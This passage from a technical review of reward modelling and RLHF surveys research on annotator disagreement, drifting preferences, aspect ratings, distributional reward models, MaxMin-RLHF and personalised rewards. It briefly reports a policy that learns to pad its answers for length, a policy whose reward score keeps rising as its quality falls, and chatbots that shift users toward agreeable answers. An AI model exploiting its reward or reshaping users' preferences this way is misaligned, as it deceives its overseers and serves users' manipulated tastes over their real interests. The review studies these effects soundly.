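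They propose measuring self-agreement by showing each annotator 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Those 500 repeats would give the overall rate of self-agreement to within about four percentage points. Estimates for individual annotators would be much less precise. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate is 68% could score anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so developers should be slow to exclude people on this basis. Repeats within one project also can't reveal changes that take months.

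### Giving old labels less weight

If preferences do change over months, a reward model trained on several years of labels will average the old preferences with the new. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO for this problem, called non-stationary DPO. They start by letting the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

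The goal is to learn the scores at the present time, T. Most labels are older than that, so the method multiplies each label's loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the label and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a label from the latest time step counts fully, one from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and one from 50 steps earlier counts about 8% as much. With γ at 1, every label counts equally and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

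Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of labels on the carpet question in each of 100 months. In the first 50 months 73% of people choose A, and in the last 50 months 27% do. The labels split evenly overall, so ordinary training gives A and B the same score. With γ at 0.95, the first 50 months have 7% of the total weight, and the fitted chance that someone prefers A is about 30%, close to the current 27%.

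The price is that discounting wastes old labels when nothing has changed. Son and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's average reward can fall short of the best available policy's. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is proportional to

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where d is the number of features in the model, B is the total amount of drift and n is the number of labels. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for typical methods that assume fixed preferences. The bound shrinks with more data only if the total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of labels. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, and labels arrive at a steady rate, the guarantee gets worse over time.

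The proof also assumes that the policy depends on its parameters in a simple way, that labels cover every time step, and that the developer knows a limit on the total drift in advance. The last assumption is demanding because the theoretical choice of γ depends on this limit and nobody has measured drift in chatbot preferences.

The researchers had to construct the drift in their experiments as well. In one, they gradually blended survey answers from the United States into answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 time steps. Non-stationary DPO then predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, made little difference.

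In another experiment, one reward model labelled the early data and a different one labelled the rest. The researchers controlled how many pairs the two models labelled differently. When the labels differed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the labels differed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and matched it when there was no drift.

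These results show that discounting works when preferences have changed drastically. Most people are unlikely to reverse 70% of their choices between chatbot responses within a few years, and the stability of the PRISM participants' statements also suggests that they wouldn't. In a third set of experiments, the researchers set γ using the true date of the switch, which a real developer wouldn't know. A developer would also have to check that an apparent shift didn't come from hiring different annotators or showing them different prompts.

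### Judgements after the consequences

People also change their assessments when they find out whether an answer worked. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated a language model's responses when they received them and again after acting on them. They frequently revised their first ratings, particularly for accuracy and relevance. For example, someone might like a confident answer about removing a stain, then follow it and ruin a carpet. She still wants the same things from a chatbot, but her first rating was a prediction that the answer would help, and it was wrong. For questions like this, the later rating is a better training target.

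People's choices can also depend on whether they are thinking about the long term, even when they learn nothing new. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who ask chatbots subjective questions about their own lives. The researchers trained models to act less like an oracle and do more to help users reason for themselves. In an ordinary comparison, participants chose the new responses 46% of the time. A separate group, asked to think about self-discovery, chose them 53% of the time. The effect is small, and the second group may partly have been doing what the question suggested. But it changed which responses the majority chose, so a developer who asked only for immediate preferences would have trained the model to act more like an oracle.

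### When the chatbot changes the user

The last kind of change is the hardest to deal with because the chatbot being trained may help cause it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. In the laboratory experiments, participants had a short interaction and immediately afterwards said which kind of partner they would want next. The researchers warn that the shift may have been a passing effect of that interaction, so they ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day, with personal topics, other topics or open-ended conversation assigned at random. This design can separate the AI's influence from ordinary drift in preferences, although choosing a partner differs from choosing between two responses.

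Suppose a user wants a chatbot that challenges her, but after a year of agreeable answers she comes to prefer agreement. The chatbot has made things worse by her original preferences but is doing well by her present ones. Measuring her preferences more accurately can't settle which should count, because both are real and stable when she expresses them.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out several goals for AI systems whose users' preferences change. Son and colleagues relate their method to two of these. The first gives priority to a chosen set of preferences, in their case present ones, and the second gives priority to people's initial preferences. Their method fits the second only in the sense that a fixed model keeps serving users according to the preferences they had when training ended.

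Discounting old labels is therefore a moral choice as well as a statistical one. Newer labels deserve more weight if people have learned more about what they need. But if earlier versions of the chatbot shaped the newer labels, discounting the old ones gives less weight to the evidence of what users wanted beforehand and trains the next version on preferences that earlier versions helped create. A pooled model that weights every year equally would preserve part of users' original view, though that isn't the purpose of equal weighting.

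## Studies with separate labels for separate qualities

An annotator's choice between two responses doesn't show how she weighed their qualities. Suppose response A is better than response B by 2 points on correctness and worse by 1 on brevity. An annotator who gives both qualities a weight of 1 picks A (2 − 1 = 1). So does one who cares only about correctness, and so does one who gives correctness a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6 (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2). Their identical labels show only that none of the three annotators cares more than twice as much about brevity as about correctness.

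These annotators would respond differently to a different pair. If A were better by 1 on correctness and worse by 1 on brevity, the annotator with equal weights would be indifferent, the one who cares only about correctness would pick A, and the third would pick B. Choices across many varied pairs can therefore reveal something about people's weights without aspect labels.

It is harder to tell which quality a score reflects when good qualities go together. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers to a question about what mitochondria do, one short and accurate, the other long and less accurate. A public reward model scored them 1.23 and −0.92, but those scores don't show whether the model responded to the error or to the length. If most training pairs were like this, the labels wouldn't show which of the two the annotators cared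 about either.

A single score can't represent preferences that run in a cycle, and a simple way of choosing can produce one. Suppose three responses have these ratings:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An annotator who compares responses on correctness, brevity and kindness might pick whichever response is better on at least two of them. She picks Y over X for brevity and kindness, Z over Y for correctness and kindness, and X over Z for correctness and brevity. A reward model trained on these choices gives all three the same score and predicts each choice with 50% confidence, although she would choose the same way every time. A model that also had the aspect ratings could learn her rule and predict all three choices.

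The cycle arises because the annotator counts wins and ignores their size. An annotator who added up weighted ratings would never produce a cycle. It is hard to know how common such cycles are, because they need at least three responses to a prompt and most preference datasets have only two.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a developer mixes criteria, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half. They trained a third on both halves, without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. They then used the models to score test pairs that each contained a safe and an unsafe response.

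| Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Held-out accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained only for that, but it gave the unsafe response the higher score in a quarter of the test pairs. One person who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could have produced the same conflict, so it doesn't require annotators with different values.

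Because Anthropic recorded which criterion annotators used, a developer can simply train two reward models, one for each criterion, and decide openly how to combine them. But each comparison has a label for only one criterion, so the data don't show how often the more helpful response was also the more harmful one. The researchers also tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a policy on them.

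### Reward models that give a spread of scores

Often nobody has recorded the criterion. Two annotators may read the same instructions differently, for example. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their distributional reward model for this situation. For each response it gives a mean score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which says how widely the score varies with the hidden context. It treats each label as if someone had drawn a score for each response from a bell curve and picked the higher one. The probability that a beats b is then

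Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. Training again minimises the log-loss.

Suppose a safe response's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An unsafe but informative response has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it does well on helpfulness labels and badly on harmlessness labels. The model gives the unsafe response a 54% chance of winning, and it ranks first by mean score. But a cautious developer could rank responses by a low quantile, such as the score each one exceeds 99% of the time. That score is about −0.2 for the safe response and −3.5 for the unsafe one, so the safe response ranks first.

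The researchers also built a categorical version, which gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Unlike a bell curve, it can have one peak near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. When they ranked responses by its mean, the unsafe response came first in 32.1% of test pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the 1% quantile, a pessimistic estimate of the score, lowered this to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The same change lowered the bell-curve version's rate from 30.5% to 20.3%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Both versions were therefore safer than the ordinary model only when the researchers ranked responses by the 1% quantile.

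Pessimism makes sense when a low score means harm, but it is a worse rule when people differ in taste. A religious reply to a grieving user might comfort some people greatly and annoy others. The wide spread in its scores would make it lose to a bland reply that nobody minded. A developer can't tell from the model's output whether a disagreement is about harm or taste.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

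r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

r² is the share of the variation in scores that the text of the prompt and response explains. If the mean scores have a variance of 4 and the average variance around each mean (σ²) is 1, r² is 0.8. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order.

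The measure fell in both versions when the researchers mixed the criteria, as it should. But a developer with only the mixed dataset would have no unmixed value to compare with, and couldn't tell from the mixed value alone that criteria were mixed, because 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. The measure also counts an annotator's momentary noise as hidden context, so a low value doesn't show that people or criteria are in lasting conflict.

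In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the distribution of scores has a particular shape. They use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then starts with random noise and, guided by those numbers, removes the noise in ten steps to produce a rating for each of 19 aspects. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 plausible sets of ratings, which may form one cluster or several. To train the network, the researchers add noise to real ratings and have the network predict that noise, skipping any aspect that nobody rated.

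They compared the results with the individual human ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. Turning the predicted distribution of helpfulness ratings into the real one would require moving each rating by 0.80 points on average. By the same measure, a crude baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every response was off by 1.03 points. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, although the baseline did slightly better on two other measures of fit.

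Separate clusters are a weak sign of disagreement. The model produced them for 63% of responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart.

The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On helpfulness comparisons from the RMB benchmark, skipping the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain scores raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the researchers had to choose a response every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points. Siththaranjan and colleagues got a much larger benefit from pessimism, perhaps because the penalty here was milder and the test didn't set two criteria against each other.

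### Asking about each quality

A more direct approach is to ask annotators about each quality separately. An early example is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu et al., 2023). Annotators marked passages in long answers by type of error, such as irrelevant or false statements, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. They could then change the policy's behaviour by changing how much weight each model's score received.

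The best-known datasets with aspect ratings are Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Annotators rate each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The public version of HelpSteer2 has 10,679 prompts with two responses each. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses these ratings to test whether a model can adjust to different target combinations of the five aspects, which overall labels alone wouldn't allow. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct comparisons to the ratings, and HelpSteer3 includes written critiques.

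The aspects overlap. Under the rating guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a response gets full marks for correctness only if it is accurate and leaves out nothing necessary, so an accurate but brief answer can lose points. It gets full marks for helpfulness only if it fits the spirit of the whole request, which is close to an overall judgement.

Defenders of a single label can object that aspect ratings mostly repeat one another. The strength of this objection depends on the correlation, ρ, between the aspects. If the gaps between two responses on two aspects follow a joint normal distribution, the aspects favour different responses in arccos(ρ)/π of pairs. That is 50% when the aspects are unrelated, 33% when ρ is 0.5, and 14% when ρ is 0.9. In the last case, an overall label would lose little information in most pairs.

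However, training can break the correlation. Longer answers may tend to be more complete in the data that annotators saw, but a policy rewarded for length can learn to pad its answers. The weights matter in the pairs where aspects conflict.

Separate ratings can also test whether annotators disagree only because they give different weights to the same perceived qualities. If so, they should agree when they rate a single quality. Wang, He and colleagues report figures that count against this explanation. In HelpSteer2, annotators' ratings of the same response differed by two points or more on helpfulness for 43% of responses, and on correctness for 42%. In MultiPref, whose annotators also compared responses aspect by aspect, at least one annotator preferred each response in 46% of pairs overall and in 43% of pairs on helpfulness.

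Harmlessness was the exception, with all the annotators agreeing in 87% of pairs. This may be partly because most of those responses were harmless, leaving little to disagree about.

Some of the remaining disagreement is surely noise, since a single careless rating can create a two-point range. Still, annotators disagreed about correctness almost as much as about helpfulness, which is surprising because correctness sounds like a matter of fact. They may have had different ideas of which details were necessary, or some may not have checked the facts. Either way, the disagreement can't come only from annotators weighting the qualities differently.

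### Turning aspect scores back into one

A policy trained with reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so the separate scores have to be weighted and combined. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that scores 19 aspects of a response, uses a second network to set the weights for each prompt. It could, for instance, give correctness more weight for a medical question than for a request for a poem.

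Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, built their own version of this design and fitted the weighting network to ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. This brings pooling back at a later stage, because the weights are a compromise that best fits everyone's overall choices. Two users who ask the same question get the same weights, so the annotators in the opening example would all get one set instead of their three. With aspect scores, though, a developer can see the compromise and change it without collecting new labels.

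Scoring aspects doesn't clearly make a reward model more accurate. Wang, He and colleagues averaged results from five benchmarks and found that ArmoRM scored 62.3, while FsfairX, a single-score model built on the same network, scored 64.3. Their diffusion model scored 66.2 when trained on ArmoRM's aspect ratings and 65.8 when trained on comparisons, though the two datasets differed in other ways. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a single-score model of similar size, had the highest score in their comparison, 76.9. The amount and quality of the training data probably matter more than whether the labels separate aspects.

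These benchmarks are a limited test because they count one response in each pair as correct, so a model gets no credit for representing a real difference in taste.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that developers should use both comparisons and aspect ratings. Because comparisons are plentiful but aspect ratings are expensive, they train one network with two outputs. They train the first, a single score, on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second, which predicts the aspect ratings, with squared error. The outputs share almost all of the network, so what it learns from one kind of label can improve its predictions of the other.

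Joint training improved both outputs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the aspect output's score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 66.0 to 79.9. With a smaller model, it raised the single-score output's result from 64.2 to 71.0, though the best rival method that used no aspect ratings reached 69.5. Some of the improvement may have come from more data, since the joint model trained on both datasets and each ordinary model trained on only one.

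They also trained policies on these scores. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's quality eventually fell while its score kept rising, whereas with the jointly trained model both kept rising. However, they measured quality with another reward model that was itself trained on pooled comparisons. The result is good evidence that aspect ratings make a pooled score harder to exploit, but it isn't evidence that the policy better serves people with different priorities.

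Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the single score does so well after joint training. Under their assumptions, for every response,

average aspect score ≥ c × single score − ε

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the response. A high single score then guarantees a decent average across aspects. The proof assumes that aspect ratings rise with the overall score, which the researchers consider reasonable but do not measure. Even then, an average can conceal a bad failure. Ratings of 4, 2 and 0 have the same average as three ratings of 2, so a response could fail completely on harmlessness and still meet the guarantee.

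Ordinary reward models may already learn about separate aspects. Huo and colleagues froze existing models and, for each one, trained a small classifier to predict a response's aspect labels from the model's internal representation. For RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary reward model, the classifier predicted correctness with 74.5% accuracy and verbosity with 81.2%. For the baseline, a similar Mistral chat model, the figures were 62.5% and 72.0%. On harmlessness, however, the reward model did slightly worse than the baseline, at 67.3% against 68.6%.

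This is some support for the single label, since the model seems to have learned from overall preferences about qualities that nobody had named. But a network can contain information that its score doesn't use. The complexity test, one of the six, also looks uninformative. Many different models got exactly 90.9% on it, which suggests that their classifiers gave the more common answer each time.

### How strongly, and for what reason

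Annotators could also say how much better one response is than the other. This might help with problems like the college example, where the minority cared much more than the majority. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use this information without assuming that everyone means the same thing by "much better". They rank each annotator's comparisons from strongest preference to weakest, and train the reward model to give the stronger preferences larger score gaps.

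Suppose an annotator strongly preferred the winner of one pair and slightly preferred the winner of another. If the fitted gaps are s₁ and s₂, training tries to maximise

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The formula gives 0.49 when the strong preference has a gap of 2 and the slight one has a gap of 1. If the gaps are swapped, the result is 0.22, so training favours giving the strong preference the larger gap. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

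Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, repeating the training 30 times. Using annotators' stated strength of preference improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by only 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training. The gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.414) and may well be zero. The researchers suggest that annotators' statements about strength are noisy. Using response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly, did not help either.

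Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better, adding 3.0 points. It also matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, although a developer would need several labels for each pair. However, agreement doesn't measure how strong a preference is, since most of the college students agreed on a choice they barely cared about.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, got similarly modest results from preference strength alone. They modified DPO so that the preferred response had to beat the rejected one by a larger margin when annotators reported a stronger preference. The resulting policy won against ordinary DPO 50.6% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 54.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, on 800 prompts.

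The larger model's win rate rose to 65.3% when the researchers also adjusted for response length and for a learned estimate of each prompt's uncertainty. Without the prompt estimate, it was 56.6%. Khorasani and colleagues caution that this estimate may reflect unclear prompts, hard tasks or errors by the models that produced it. They trained each policy once, and a single-score reward model picked the winners. Stated strength could still help find what is best on average for people who care to different degrees, but neither study measured that.

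Written critiques can give the reason for a choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. In one example, a model and a human reviewer chose the same answer about the causes of the French Revolution. The model wrote that both answers were accurate and that the winner was better organised. The human had rejected the other answer because it contained historical errors. Under an ordinary label, which records only the choice, the model's judgement would have counted as entirely correct.

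On HelpSteer3, the researchers judged the model's critique to be flawed in roughly 20–30% of the cases where the model had picked the right response, and more often for some models. In training, they therefore gave a model no reward for the wrong choice, a reward of 1 for the right choice, and a bonus on top of that if the main points of its critique also matched the human's. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on new HelpSteer3 comparisons when trained this way than when trained only on the choices.

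The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to decide whether two critiques matched. In a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, this method gave the right verdict 86% of the time, compared with 49% when they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether a critique was sound. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained a model to predict the bonus for comparisons that had no human critique. They report about the same benefit with far fewer human critiques.

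A model trained to match whichever human critique is in the dataset can lose the bonus for making a good point that the reviewer didn't mention. If one annotator prefers an answer for its accuracy and another for its brevity, this training pools their reasons just as ordinary training pools their choices. The critiques still show that the reasons differed, though, so a developer could treat those reasons separately.

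### Trade-offs that a list can miss

Any fixed list of qualities leaves something out. HelpSteer's five aspects don't include humour, respect for a user's religion or harmlessness, so Huo and colleagues had to take their harmlessness labels from another dataset. Wang, He and colleagues criticise earlier aspect-based models for relying on a fixed list, although their own aspect-based version uses ArmoRM's 19 aspects. Rubrics written for each prompt are more flexible, but they still cover only what their author thought of.

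Unlike separate labels, an overall label can reflect qualities that nobody thought to ask about. For example, if annotators reject enough responses because they are condescending, a reward model could learn to give condescending responses lower scores.

Overall labels can also reflect how aspects interact. Suppose someone prefers the shorter of two correct answers but the longer of two wrong answers, because the extra detail makes the mistake easier to spot. No fixed weights on correctness and brevity can fit both choices, because brevity would have to raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second. A neural network trained on this person's overall choices could learn both preferences.

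A developer can check how much a list of qualities misses by collecting aspect ratings and overall choices for the same responses, as HelpSteer2 now does. If a model given only the aspect ratings predicts an annotator's choices about as well as her own repeated choices do, the list probably covers most of what matters to her. If the model does much worse, she may be using a quality that isn't on the list, combining the listed ones in a way the model can't represent, or giving unreliable ratings. Having her repeat some of the ratings too would show how much of the shortfall comes from unreliable ratings.

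## Training experiments with simulated groups of annotators

With simulated annotators, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can check whether a training method finds it. They also set the size of each group and how sharply the groups conflict.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, studied how inaccurate a single reward model must be for a minority. They measured the difference between two groups as total variation distance. For one pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' chances of preferring response A. Suppose 80% of annotators pick the short carpet answer 10% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 90% of the time. The distance is 0.8. The pooled labels favour the short answer 26% of the time, 16 percentage points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's.

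In general, with two groups, the pooled rate misses a group by the distance multiplied by the other group's share. The reward model's parameters must therefore differ from those of a model fitted to one group alone. For a linear reward, the researchers prove that

‖θ − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where θ stands for the pooled parameters, θ_u for the parameters that fit group u, η for the group's share of the population, and D for the maximum length of a response's feature vector. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. With more, the bound covers only a group that is further from some other group than all the rest are.

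Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a similar bound on the reward a group loses because the policy was trained on pooled labels instead of that group's labels. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but no single policy, including the one their own method produces, can be ideal for two groups that want different things. The theorem doesn't show that some other single policy would be a better compromise.

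The method first sorts annotators into groups with expectation-maximisation, much as EM-DPO does. Unlike EM-DPO, it fits a reward model for each group and assigns each annotator entirely to one group at a time. The developer then trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and training the policy a little further for that group.

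In a small test, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled 80% of the comparisons, preferring the more positive review, and the other 20% favoured the shorter one. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. These preferences were easy to reconcile because a review can be both positive and short.

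In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority annotators. The accuracy figures below come from one pair of groups, and the win rates are averages over three pairs. A trained policy wins when GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, prefers its response to the original Tulu2-7B's.

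| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With a 10:1 majority, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy on a test set with the same 10:1 mix would be about 69%, the same as for the evenly split population.

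The win rates are weaker evidence for the remedy. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on evenly split annotators, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. In that comparison, the minority gains about four points and the majority about one, but with only 50 test prompts, gains this small could be chance. The sorting step put every annotator in the right group by the fourth round, but the number of groups was set to two in advance, and the groups were apparently equal in size. A minority of one in eleven annotators might be harder to identify.

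### Whether to serve the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their policy step by the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. People can reasonably reject this moral position, and it can also backfire. In the college example, poorer students value seeing the grant information at 1, and the others value not seeing it at 0.1. If the chatbot includes the information in a share p of its replies, the poorer students get p on average and the others get 0.1 × (1 − p). The lower of the two averages is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/11. The rule therefore leaves the grant information out of 91% of replies, because the students who barely care can never get more than 0.1 and count as the worst off once p exceeds 1/11.

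As Shirali and colleagues showed, adding a constant to one group's scores can also change what the rule picks, although nobody's choices have changed.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, try to fix this. They point out that if one group's scores are lower than everyone else's for every response, the policy will mostly serve that group. They therefore replace each reward with

r(x, y) − β log E[exp(r(x, y′)/β)]

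where the average, E, is over responses y′ from the starting model. Adding a constant to a group's scores then has no effect. But this makes the starting model the baseline for judging who is badly off, which is another choice that someone could dispute.

With rewards on this scale, Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that the best policy for the worst-off group is a blend of the policies trained for each group separately. The blend's probability for a response is proportional to the product of the group policies' probabilities, each raised to a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If one group's policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and the other's with 10%, 60% and 30%, a blend with equal weights writes C 38% of the time and A and B 31% each. It therefore favours the response that both groups find tolerable.

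Serving the worst-off group therefore amounts to maximising a weighted sum of rewards, with an algorithm choosing the weights. Maximising average utility would instead weight each group by its size. The egalitarian rule ignores size, which can leave most people worse off. If 99 people want A and one wants B just as strongly, the rule gives each response half the time, and the 99 get what they want only half as often as they could. A developer might accept this if the wrong answer would seriously harm the one person, but probably not if the disagreement is about formatting.

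### Inferring a code for each user

A chatbot that can respond differently to different users has less need for a compromise. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model an extra input, z, a short list of numbers that acts as a code for the user's tastes. The choice formula becomes

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

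A second network, the encoder, works out the code from a few of the user's comparisons. It gives a range of plausible codes, which is wide when the comparisons contain little information about the user. The researchers train both networks together, so that codes drawn from this range help the reward model predict that user's choices. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, which makes it harder for the encoder to memorise each user separately. The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but no other information about that person is needed.

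In the paper's illustration, some users want detailed responses and others want concise ones, so an ordinary reward model scores the two alike. When a new user picks concise responses a few times, the encoder produces a code that gives concise responses higher scores, without retraining. The distributional reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues would show that people disagree about length, but not which length this user prefers.

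The fitted scores can be much larger for some users than for others, which destabilises policy training. Poddar and colleagues use a pairwise classification scheme to keep everyone's scores within the same bounds. They also use the encoder's uncertainty to choose which questions to ask a new user, so that they can identify that user's tastes from fewer answers.

In tests on three simulated robot tasks and two language tasks with conflicting users, the method reportedly outperformed existing approaches by 10–25%. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method by giving the code less influence when the user's preferences are unclear.

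### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler structure. One network, φ, turns each response into a list of features, and each user u has a list of weights, w_u. The user's reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

which means multiplying each feature by the user's weight for it and adding up the results. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response A has 3 units of detail and 1 of warmth, and B has 1 of detail and 2 of warmth. Ann's weights are 1 and −1, so she gives A a reward of 3 − 1 = 2 and B a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 3 means that she picks A 95% of the time. Ben's weights are −1 and 1, so his rewards are −2 and 1 and he picks A 5% of the time. Their pooled labels split evenly, and an ordinary reward model would learn nothing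 from them.

In training, the method learns the features and a set of weights for each annotator from everyone's labels, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights using ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and needs few examples. If a new user, Cara, cares only about warmth, with weights of 0 and 1, the model predicts that she picks A 27% of the time, although nobody like her was in the training data. LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition also build each person's reward from shared components.

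Barreto and colleagues also calculate how much personalising could gain. A developer who must pick a response before knowing the user can do no better than the majority's choice, which pleases the user 73% of the time on the carpet question. Knowing the user helps only when some people consistently lean away from the majority. If 73 out of 100 people always pick A and the other 27 always pick B, it raises the figure to 100%, but if everyone wavers and picks A 73% of the time, it doesn't help.

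The experiments show the same dependence. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each of 120 simulated annotators had a set of weights on those four ratings. The reward model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, had no access to the ratings.

In one population, most annotators cared mainly about a single quality. Because the ratings tend to rise and fall together, four annotators who each cared about only one quality would all agree on 54% of the training pairs. Personalising helped little for two of the three new users, whose tastes were close to the average, but clearly helped the third, who disliked a quality that others valued.

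In another population, the researchers built the annotators around six pairs of opposite tastes. The pooled model's accuracy fell to chance, while the personalised model did about as well for new users as it had before. Adjusting the pooled model to each new user afterwards worked better than chance but less well than the personalised model, because the pooled model had learned its features without information about who made each choice.

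The researchers then replaced the four ratings with simple measurements, such as a response's length and its number of adjectives. The personalised model now predicted new users' choices 80–90% of the time. They also had it pick the best of 40 responses after it had learned from 30 of the user's comparisons. For one user, ignoring ties, the personalised model's pick scored higher on the user's own formula than the pooled model's pick 66% of the time.

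Barreto and colleagues also tried to reproduce the variational method's test on UltraFeedback. Their model scored 61.61%, against the 61.49% that Poddar and colleagues reported. The two methods therefore seem about equally accurate on this test, which makes the simpler one attractive.

### Adapting from examples alone

Some language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this ability to predict a new person's preferences. The model receives some of that person's comparisons, followed by a new pair, and predicts which option the person will choose. Its parameters do not change.

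They prove that a simple version of this design makes lasting errors for some new people when it is given only which response won. Suppose two responses differ by one unit on a single feature, and a person's weight on that feature is θ. If her choices are recorded as +1 and −1, their average is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. The simple model can only estimate θ by multiplying this average by a fixed number. If that number is right for people with a weight of 1, the model estimates a weight of about 2.1 for someone whose real weight is 4, and it predicts that she picks her favourite 89% of the time when the true figure is 98%. With several features, these errors can also change which response the model predicts she will choose.

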